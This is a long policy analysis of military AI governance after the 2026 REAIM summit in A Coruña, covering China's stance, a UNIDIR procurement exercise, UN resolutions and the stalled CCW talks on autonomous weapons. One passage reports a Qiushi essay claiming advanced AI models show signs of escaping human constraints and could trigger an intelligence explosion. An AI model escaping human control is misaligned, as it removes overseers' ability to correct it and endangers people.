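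Experts have done more of the detailed work than officials. *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (CISS, 2026) reports that Xiao, CISS's deputy director, spoke in A Coruña about the work on confidence-building measures in CISS's unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution. The dialogue's fourteenth round took place in Munich a week later, with over 40 participants. The main topics included terminology around "loss of control", levels of AI risk and misuse by non-state groups (CISS, 2026).

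Terminology is worth discussing even at a fourteenth meeting because differences in usage could cause misunderstandings. An officer might use "loss of control" for a drone that has lost its radio link, while an AI researcher might mean a system that resists being switched off. A hotline message that used the phrase without explanation could cause alarm. Officials would still need to adopt any glossary the experts produced, because the experts cannot commit their governments.

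### What the Chinese armed forces are building

China's diplomats openly acknowledge that its armed forces want AI. In their readout from A Coruña, they promised to advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for equipping and reorganising forces around AI and other advanced technologies. Xi has told the People's Liberation Army to speed this up, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater craft.

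These ambitions and exhibits don't show how widely Chinese units use AI or how much they let it decide. CSET's report is about the obstacles to the programme. China's secrecy makes actual use harder to assess there than in the United States, where journalists and former officials discuss systems like Maven in public.

Some Chinese scholars support both building military AI and regulating it. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and set off an arms race. They recommend that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI while promoting a global framework to govern military AI. States that fear falling behind often take this position, and American officials make a similar argument about China.

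### The sceptical reading and the reply to it

Sceptics think China's proposals are mainly meant to improve its image and restrain its rivals. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the 2021 paper as an attempt to look like "a responsible international player". Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary*, a critique of the 2025 white paper, argues that by putting the main burden on the United States and Russia, China makes its own refusal to discuss nuclear limits look principled.

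China's military AI proposals give this reading some support. A ban on seeking "absolute military advantage" would most constrain whichever country is ahead, and removing trade barriers would help Chinese companies buy advanced chips. China's promise of human control is also qualified. From the 2021 paper to Shen's remarks in June 2026, Chinese officials have said that "relevant" weapon systems should stay under human control, without explaining which systems those are. The word may be routine diplomatic language, but it would allow China to exempt almost any weapon.

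Chinese officials also use the principles to criticise the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI and the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and against using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). A month earlier, China had declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration, which called for accountability and human judgement in the use of military AI.

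China's defenders can reply that every large power proposes rules that suit it. The United States based much of its Political Declaration on what the Pentagon was already doing, and few Western governments thought this made the declaration insincere. The main elements of China's position are also the same in 2026 as in 2021, while American policy shifted sharply when Trump succeeded Biden.

A stronger reply is that China's leaders have their own reasons to want control. The Communist Party commands the army and is unlikely to welcome weapons that act without orders, a danger the white paper calls "unauthorized actions". The party also discusses the problem at home. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an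 intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong from the same month. The essay is hard to dismiss as a message for foreign diplomats because Qiushi is written largely for party officials, but it concerns AI in general and sets no rules for the army.

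This makes it plausible that China means what it says about human control, but it does less to resolve doubts about China's openness. Li promised "policy transparency" in A Coruña, and China could publish its own rules on autonomy in weapons without endorsing any declaration. Those rules would also show which systems it considers "relevant".

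## The endorsing states' case for shared practice

Several governments that endorsed the A Coruña declaration argue that testing, training and oversight make armed forces better at fighting as well as more careful. In his speech to the summit, printed in Revista Española de Defensa, Spain's defence chief, López Calderón, said armed forces need new technology to achieve "combat superiority", partly because personnel are hard to recruit. He argued that ethical standards let a force exploit AI while closely monitoring the risks.

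The Dutch government explained the reasoning in more detail in its *National contribution to SG report* (2025), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It sees speed and scale as the main military benefits of AI, but warns that a system may be poorly adapted to its context, behave unpredictably or propose something unlawful. Testing can reveal such faults before deployment, and training teaches operators what the system can't do. Without that training, they may trust its wrong outputs or ignore its correct ones, and either mistake wastes the advantage the system was bought to provide.

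British officials add public support to the argument, writing in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that dealing with problems early can "strengthen public trust" and "safeguard operational effectiveness". Ukraine, which is using these systems in a war, has taken a similar position. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of intent* on a British-Ukrainian AI partnership, the two countries' leaders commit themselves to "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" defence AI. A phrase in a partnership document is little evidence of how Ukrainian units test their software.

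In its submission, the Dutch government also warns that more human control does not guarantee more responsible AI, and that international governance should not hamper innovation within existing law. The second point is close to the American position. The two governments seem to differ less on how tightly to regulate military AI than on whether to work out good practice with other countries.

The argument is convincing for testing and training, which any competent army would want anyway, but it would be weaker for a rule that banned an effective use of AI. In the Reuters report in Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, acknowledged that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over restraint, but he thought rapid development by Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent.

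### Allies, smaller states and crises

Alberto Ucelay, who closed the summit for Spain, argued that "on its own, no country can face new challenges". But it isn't obvious what the declaration adds for NATO members. López Calderón said the alliance's own principles for responsible AI, such as traceability and reliability, are mandatory for any AI system within it.

Shared practice is probably more useful when NATO members work with partners outside the alliance. The Global Commission held a closed-door roundtable in A Coruña on cooperation between defence institutions and research centres. According to HCSS, the participating countries included Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia and Singapore. French and Australian ships might hunt for a submarine together, each using AI to classify sounds. If both systems report a submarine with 90 per cent confidence, the commander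 needs to know whether the two navies tested that figure in the same way. As a first step, they could use the "universally agreed terminology" that the United Kingdom called for in its submission to the Secretary-General.

Smaller states have a different interest, because a country that buys its software abroad will get whatever safeguards the seller and the seller's government chose unless it helps to shape global frameworks on military AI. Kenya's defence secretary, Soipan Tuya, has argued that Africa must help to shape them, according to Kenya News Agency's *Kenya reaffirms commitment to responsible use of AI in Defence sector*. Ghana, represented in A Coruña by its deputy foreign minister, James Gyakye Quayson, supported "experience-sharing and collaboration", according to Pulse Ghana's *Ghana pledges responsible and human-controlled use of AI in military operations* (2026). It also asked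 for "meaningful human oversight", a firmer phrase than the declaration's.

The United Kingdom expects AI to "compress decision times dramatically" and thinks new risks of accident and escalation will require new protocols. The Dutch worry that one side's software could misread the other's intentions. By this argument, officials need to agree on a hotline procedure and practise it before a crisis. That only works if both sides take part, and without India the declaration does little for the border between India and Pakistan, one of the most dangerous in the world.

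### What buyers asked for in the UNIDIR exercise

South Korea, which had called for concrete actions at the end of the Seoul summit, joined Spain in funding a UNIDIR study of how governments might put their principles into practice. The institute launched it in A Coruña. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. The United States took part in the Geneva consultation.

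At each consultation, officials and some participants from companies, universities and civil society played the role of a government in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three AI systems: equipment to disrupt enemy radio and radar, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance vehicles, and decision support software for commanders. For each system, every participant voted for their top three safeguards from a list of ten.

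Afina reports the results as shares of each region's votes because attendance varied. Everyone had three votes, so rough numbers of people can be estimated from the shares. The smallest numbers that fit the votes on decision support are 43 in Africa, 32 in Asia-Pacific, 23 in West Asia and the Middle East, 10 in Europe and North America, and 9 in Latin America and the Caribbean, or about 117 in all. A single vote in the European and North American group therefore moved its result by three percentage points. Afina warns that the figures show the priorities people expressed, not regional positions.

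The table shows the percentage of votes on decision support that went to each of the eight most popular safeguards. If the votes were spread evenly over all ten safeguards, each would get 10 per cent. The highest possible score is 33 per cent.

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
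| Supplier responsible for lasting reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Access to training data and test records | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Regular performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
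| Independent outside review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |

(The published column for Europe and North America adds up to only 93 per cent, so it probably contains a small error.)

Roughly half the voters in each region chose legal reviews, so participants evidently thought that software advising on the use of force needs legal review even though it isn't itself a weapon. This helps answer a question that paragraph 16 of the declaration leaves unclear, which is whether states should review such software. For the jamming equipment, the share choosing legal reviews ranged from 3 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East to 23 per cent in Europe and North America. For the surveillance swarm, reliability came first in every region except Latin America and the Caribbean, where legal reviews did.

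The regions disagreed more about who should maintain a system and who should review it. Many participants wanted the buyer to take over all maintenance, but most of them also said they lacked the staff and skills to do it. Participants in Islamabad linked the demand to fears of outside interference. Independent review was popular in Europe and North America but had almost no support in Africa or Asia-Pacific. Afina's summary lists it among the measures that scored low in all regions, which doesn't match the annex. Some participants feared that outside reviewers would leak secrets, and suggested vetting them thoroughly or giving the job to a parliamentary body.

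These results support the endorsing states' claim that common practice is possible, at least on legal reviews. Common testing will be harder if governments don't want outsiders to see their test results.

In a second exercise, participants investigated an incident in which an AI system had caused harm. They pointed out that a buyer in a developing country may have no legal recourse against a foreign supplier unless the contract settles liability in advance. Model contract terms would be an inexpensive form of help that a ministry with few lawyers could use immediately.

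### What states said about REAIM

States at the consultations credited REAIM with bringing them together with industry. Several said the first two summit documents had informed their national policies, and some said the discussions had informed their legal reviews of weapons. Many African AI strategies emerged in 2024 and 2025, which participants attributed partly to the 2024 consultations. That is plausible but hard to verify, since governments around the world were writing AI strategies in those years.

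States that already had a national AI policy found the documents easier to endorse, and some without one gave the lack of a policy as a reason for not endorsing. Helping governments write a policy could therefore bring in more endorsers. Many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, so not endorsing it does not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

Some of the complaints should be easy to address. A few governments saw the Blueprint's text only at the summit, and some had received separate invitations to different ministries, which caused friction at home. Others mentioned visas and the reliance on English. The more serious complaints were that REAIM was led by the West, lacked a long-term strategy and had no way to preserve officials' knowledge when they changed jobs. A significant number of states also doubted that a forum outside the UN was the right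 place for governments to deliberate.

Several Latin American states objected to the Blueprint's nuclear passage for a different reason than China did. They feared that rules for using AI with nuclear weapons would make the weapons themselves seem legitimate. The A Coruña text removed that obstacle, but only three states in the region endorsed it.

### Carrying on without the great powers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers should continue REAIM whatever the United States and China do. They say armed forces are already adopting AI and want to know how to use it safely and effectively. Diplomats at the UN tend to focus on restrictions and move slowly, so they may lose touch with the systems they hope to govern. REAIM can connect diplomats with the armed forces because officers and engineers also attend.

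Horowitz and Kahn would always invite Washington and Beijing, but they think the other governments should not worry about how much the two take part. They accept that this makes a broad international consensus less likely. In return, middle powers and developing countries would get practical rules and training, especially if REAIM took over the capacity-building of the stalled US Political Declaration. They call it a mistake to scale back instead and wait for American policy to settle.

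Much of what states requested at the UNIDIR consultations fits this plan, including courses that train future instructors, a collection of good practices and a single contact point for REAIM. None of these needs American or Chinese approval, but they do need money and permanent staff, and Horowitz and Kahn don't say who would provide them. The American programme could draw on the Pentagon's experience and personnel. So far, REAIM has relied on its hosts and on UNIDIR, whose director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that the series was at an "inflection point". UNIDIR also warned that REAIM and the growing UN processes need to be coherent with each other if governments are to make good use of limited resources.

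Shared training could stop a Kenyan or Chilean officer from trusting a bad AI recommendation, but it would do much less to prevent a clash between American and Chinese drones.

### Nairobi and the question of a fourth document

The fourth REAIM summit will take place in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, announced it in Geneva on 19 June 2026, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027, a First* (2026). It will come 14 months after A Coruña, a shorter gap than either of the previous two. Kenya will be the first African host, which may soften the complaint that REAIM is a Western project. The country also has experience from the Seoul summit and the African consultations.

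In February, RSIS argued that after three consensus documents, a future summit may need to focus on how to put guardrails into practice, because states would otherwise remain free to pursue military advantage through AI without limits. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) proposes three alternatives to another document. States could set up working groups to write guidelines on particular issues, as the United States once planned, create a permanent forum with companies, or expand the regional consultations to train more governments.

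One reply is that the earlier documents have been useful, since some officials at the consultations used them when drafting national policy. Some wanted more detail for that purpose, though others preferred to keep the text general. Harjani also argues that REAIM remains a good place to build consensus on technical matters such as testing, because the UN report and the June exchanges in Geneva had not yet identified specific areas of agreement. In the declaration, the endorsers describe REAIM's added value as the ability to "generate, test, and refine practical ideas", which suits a working group at least as well as a ministerial text.

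Thigo said that Kenya's summit would focus on "practical implementation", including capacity-building and closer work with industry, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa's first*. But he did not rule out a fourth document.

RSIS is right that another list of principles would add little while the 45 endorsers still have 21 recommendations to carry out. A short report on what they have done so far would be more useful. Kenya could start by asking each endorser to come to Nairobi with the name of its focal point under paragraph 21.

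## The case for United Nations rules and binding law

Some governments and campaigners think that a voluntary declaration by a few dozen states is the wrong tool for limiting military AI. They include Austria, Brazil and Mexico, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations. In a press release during the A Coruña summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws to protect civilians and dismissed the expected declaration as "unenforceable guidelines".

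This criticism combines the claim that all states should take part in writing the rules, which in practice means working through the UN, with the claim that the rules should be legally binding. Either goal can be achieved without the other, because the General Assembly can include all states without binding any of them, and a group of like-minded governments could write a treaty that binds its members while much of the world stays away.

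| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM declaration | States that the hosts invite | None | No |
| General Assembly resolution | All 193 UN members | Generally a recommendation | No, states vote |
| New protocol to the CCW | The convention's 128 parties | Binding on states that join the protocol | Yes |
| Treaty negotiated by vote, inside or outside the UN | States that choose to come | Binding on states that join | No |

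The two aims also tend to conflict, because governments that insist on including every country usually have to accept weaker rules. Even a strict treaty would not bind the United States, China or Russia without their consent.

Countries can seek binding law and still endorse a voluntary text in the meantime. Seven countries led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026, and four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of A Coruña endorsers. The other three (Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand) are not on the list, but they did not endorse the 2023 text either.

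### Two resolutions on military AI as a whole

Large majorities in the General Assembly passed Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored after the Seoul summit. In the first, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. The tallies below come from the official record of the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Arms Control Association and a UN press report on the 2025 vote.

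| | Resolution 79/239 | Resolution 80/58 |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee | November 2024: 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | 6 November 2025: 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| General Assembly | 24 December 2024: 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | 1 December 2025: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Not among those against or abstaining | Not among those against or abstaining |
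| Main result | A report by the Secretary-General | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |

Only Russia and North Korea opposed the first resolution. They also opposed the second, as did Burundi, Israel and the United States, whose diplomats said they feared a global governance regime. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China must therefore have voted for both resolutions unless its delegates missed the votes, which is unlikely.

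No other NATO member opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained. This weakens the theory that Poland and the Baltic states stayed off the A Coruña list for fear of annoying Washington, because two months before the summit they did not side with Washington, or even abstain, on a resolution about the same subject. The dispute over Greenland worsened in the meantime, so their calculations may have changed, but the vote makes discomfort with the declaration's details a somewhat better explanation.

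The UN clearly draws wider participation than REAIM. Resolution 80/58 received nearly four times as many votes as Pathways to Action has endorsers. But governments that voted for the resolution were agreeing to hold a meeting, whereas the declaration's endorsers accepted recommendations on audit trails and legal reviews. Many of the resolution's supporters would presumably have hesitated if it had contained the same recommendations.

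The work the resolutions started has been cautious. The Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, summarises the views that states submitted and leaves their individual positions as they were. It was the first report on the subject by a Secretary-General, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

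States then discussed the report for three days in Geneva in June 2026. Their mandate allowed them to share views on its conclusions, on proposals for new norms and on next steps, but not to agree on anything. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to write a factual summary for the First Committee's autumn session. Informal meetings like this let governments test ideas without being held to them, which helps states that have no policy yet. But when the meeting ended, the subject still had no negotiating body and no text to negotiate.

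The consensus-based framework that China called for at the United Nations would include all 193 member states, but it would also give each of them a veto. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been talking for years about autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject than military AI, without agreeing on rules.

### Nuclear command and control

Mexico introduced a separate resolution on AI in the systems that leaders would use to order a nuclear attack. The General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, the same day as Resolution 80/58. In it, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

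The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Several of these states, including China and the United States, have nevertheless promised human control over nuclear use in other texts. One reason may be that the resolution covers more than the decision to launch. For example, a communications system could include software that chooses how to route messages between a headquarters and a submarine, and nobody would expect a person to supervise each routing choice.

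The resolution also ties its demand for human control to disarmament. The Assembly asked for human control only "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, and the resolution's official text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins by calling elimination the only absolute guarantee against their use. Nuclear-armed states often vote against such language whatever else a resolution contains, so their votes are weak evidence that they want machines to make launch decisions. The votes do show how little a large majority can achieve when nine states own all the weapons.

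Binding law would face the same difficulty. Denise Garcia, a member of the Global Commission, argued in A Coruña that states should outlaw the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, as Ermert reported. Such a treaty would be pointless without nuclear-armed members. A modest joint statement by the nuclear powers would probably be more useful here than a strict treaty among everyone else.

### What a treaty on autonomous weapons would contain

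The demand for binding law is strongest on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. That is almost three times the number that have endorsed the non-binding A Coruña declaration, although countries that support a treaty in principle may not accept a particular one.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable or that target people directly. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

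The scheme is less sweeping than the phrase "killer robot ban" suggests. Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, would probably fall into the restricted tier, so an army could use it against military radars over a limited area and for a limited time. A drone that searched a trench for human shapes and attacked whatever it found would be prohibited, even if its software worked well.

The ICRC argues that new law is needed because the user of an autonomous weapon often doesn't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The law of armed conflict requires judgements about a particular attack, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. An officer who launches a weapon in the morning can hardly make that judgement about a strike in the afternoon, after a school bus has arrived. The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts such weapons but thinks it "does not provide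 all the answers". It also expects clear rules to help manufacturers, who could otherwise face expensive redesigns when a buyer's lawyers object.

A treaty would also be harder to abandon than a declaration. The American political declaration on military AI stopped functioning when the administration changed, and no state had to withdraw from it. Leaving a treaty normally requires formal notice and often a debate at home. States can still leave, as Poland and the Baltic states showed when they decided to leave the mine ban treaty.

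Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Just Security, and the First Committee has voted on the subject every year since. Stop Killer Robots reported a vote of 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining in 2025, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour at 163 in October 2026. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the Assembly as a source of "moral and political pressure". So far, the Assembly's majorities have used that pressure mostly to urge on the experts working under the CCW in Geneva.

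Those experts had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described the planned result as a non-binding text that could pave the way for negotiations. The group agreed on a text in September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Stop Killer Robots considers a prohibition on systems that target people critical, but the draft lacked one even before the agreement. The campaign still backed the draft as a basis for negotiation and hoped to add the prohibition later.

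### The November conference in Geneva

The parties to the CCW began their seventh review conference on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In August he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, had called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

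Decisions at the conference required consensus on both procedure and substance, meaning that the chair asks whether anyone objects instead of counting votes. On the first morning, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and the other delegations continued informally to get around the veto, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest at the exclusion of countries outside the convention, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

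A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed over the following days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
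| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |
| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, since the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that the CCW is the right forum for the subject. The CCW suits Russia because it can block anything there that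 it dislikes.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as weakening the text together, and the newsletter's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for stronger international law. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. At the start, the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

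These accounts are compatible. Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate, and the United States got an outcome close to what it wanted without having to cast the veto itself. Løvold names only Russia as objecting to the 2:00 text, so the United States might have accepted it if Russia had.

China expressed support for a new protocol, or openness to one, according to Bot Mutiny, which fits its votes in the General Assembly and its statements since 2021. But China has always limited its demand for human control to "relevant" weapon systems, and nobody in Geneva got as far as testing what it would give up. American delegates said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week.

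European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a treaty within a year. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. According to the Guardian, European and NATO states generally supported or were willing to accept a protocol, while the United Kingdom, France and Germany favoured a non-binding agreement. France and Germany would most likely have accepted a protocol that let them decide later how far it bound them.

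Six of the states that resisted binding rules (Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey) had endorsed Pathways to Action, and South Korea helped to found REAIM. This partly supports the campaigners' suspicion that governments use voluntary guidelines as a substitute for law. But four of the seven states leading the push for a treaty had also endorsed it, so the suspicion applies to some of the declaration's supporters and not to the document itself.

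### A glass half full

Under the final decision, a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The result could be a binding protocol, optional guidelines or something in between. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators called the decision better than nothing. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate.

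Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The optimistic view has some merit, because the experts can now draft the complete text of an instrument, whereas their old mandate covered only a set of elements. But any of the 128 parties can still refuse to adopt it in 2028 or to make it binding. The states that wanted a treaty gave up their deadline and the aim of binding law, while Russia conceded very little.

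One way for supporters of a treaty to get round the veto is Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views and must convene a conference open to all states if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 parties, and reports that 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The majority would be lost if two of them changed their minds, and some may not want to negotiate over Russian and American objections. The conference might also face a veto, because Article 8 requires it to adopt protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus.

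The General Assembly is a safer route because it can start treaty negotiations by vote. Before the A Coruña summit, Just Security predicted loud calls to use the Assembly if the CCW failed to agree on a full negotiating mandate. States could also negotiate outside the UN. Stop Killer Robots says that starting negotiations matters more than the choice of forum, and that states which value international law must go ahead even if others refuse. The campaign therefore puts binding rules before universal participation, while China's stated priorities are close to the reverse.

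### Software that a treaty would not cover

Pathways to Action covers more than autonomous weapons. A treaty on those weapons would miss other parts of what it covers, most importantly decision support systems.

The software that proposes rocket launchers as targets is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves each strike. A treaty could ban every weapon on the ICRC's list and still let an army have the officer approve a target every six seconds. Strict rules on autonomy might encourage this, since adding a person with an "approve" button could be the easiest way to comply. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" partly to close this gap, but states would have to agree on what makes control meaningful.

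Elizabeth Minor, Stop Killer Robots' head of policy, wanted the military AI discussed at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, according to the campaign's statement on the A Coruña summit. No group of states is currently negotiating law that would do this. The A Coruña declaration's paragraphs on operators' training and fatigue, and on audit trails, are voluntary, but they cover software that the talks in Geneva mostly leave aside.

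Progress on autonomous weapons could delay rules for the rest of military AI. Just Security doubts that states would agree to a second formal process in the General Assembly if they started treaty talks on autonomous weapons there. They might then merge the two subjects or give REAIM lower priority. Small foreign ministries would have to send the same two or three officials to all the meetings.

### A treaty without the main military powers

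Opponents argue that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only the states that need it least. Panama, one of the seven countries leading the push, has no army, and Austria and Ireland are neutral states with small armed forces. None of them is likely to start an arms race in autonomous weapons, while Russia, Israel and the United States could develop such weapons as before. A treaty might also complicate alliances. Belgium, for instance, could be legally unable to join a NATO operation that relied on a type of American drone it had banned.

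This argument is persuasive about the largest powers, at least in the short term, but weaker about everyone else. Autonomous weapons can be inexpensive, and the ICRC expects them to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations as well as armies. If a treaty restricted production and exports, a hundred members could make the weapons harder to obtain even if the biggest producers stayed out. Brazil, another of the seven, has large armed forces and an arms industry, so joining would be a real commitment.

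The opponents also tend to overlook how much has to be conceded to keep a reluctant power in the talks. In November the majority removed the protocol, the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions to satisfy Russia, which still has no obligation to accept whatever the experts produce. A treaty without Russia would at least contain rules. The record of earlier treaties, such as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, can help in judging whether those rules would eventually affect the conduct of states outside the treaty.

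The objection applies to Pathways to Action too, so a government that backs REAIM but rejects a partial treaty needs a different reason. The best is that states can revise a declaration at the next summit, whereas a treaty would be hard to amend if the technology changed.

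## Does restraint cost a military advantage?

Two remarks by the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, in A Coruña suggest different answers. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, he described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions on military AI but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead. He also said that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that the two "go hand-in-hand".

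In a true prisoner's dilemma, a fast-moving rival is a reason to drop restrictions, so the second remark makes sense only if responsible use also brings some benefit, for instance if tested systems work better in battle. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), by the academic Mark Tsagas, largely accepts the first remark and stresses the fear that a "less conscientious enemy" could exploit any limits. Whether that fear is justified depends on what a government gives up by accepting them.

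### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain some kind of military AI or to develop it without limits ("arm"). Game theorists call a state's four payoffs T (temptation) for arming while the other restrains, R (reward) when both restrain, P (punishment) when both arm, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for restraining alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table shows one state's payoffs, with T, R, P and S set to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its rival faces the same choice.

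| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State arms | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival shows restraint, arming brings a state 5 points instead of 3. If the rival arms, arming brings 1 instead of 0. Arming is better either way, so both states arm and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. More trust wouldn't help, because a state gains the most from arming when it is certain its rival will show restraint.

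*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why AI rivalry might have these payoffs. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. If ψ is 1 and both states add ten units of capability, neither is more secure, but both have paid for the build-up and accepted the risks of haste. If only one state adds ten units, the other ends up ten units less secure. The dilemma also depends on the assumption that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability, because otherwise a careful state would not fall behind.

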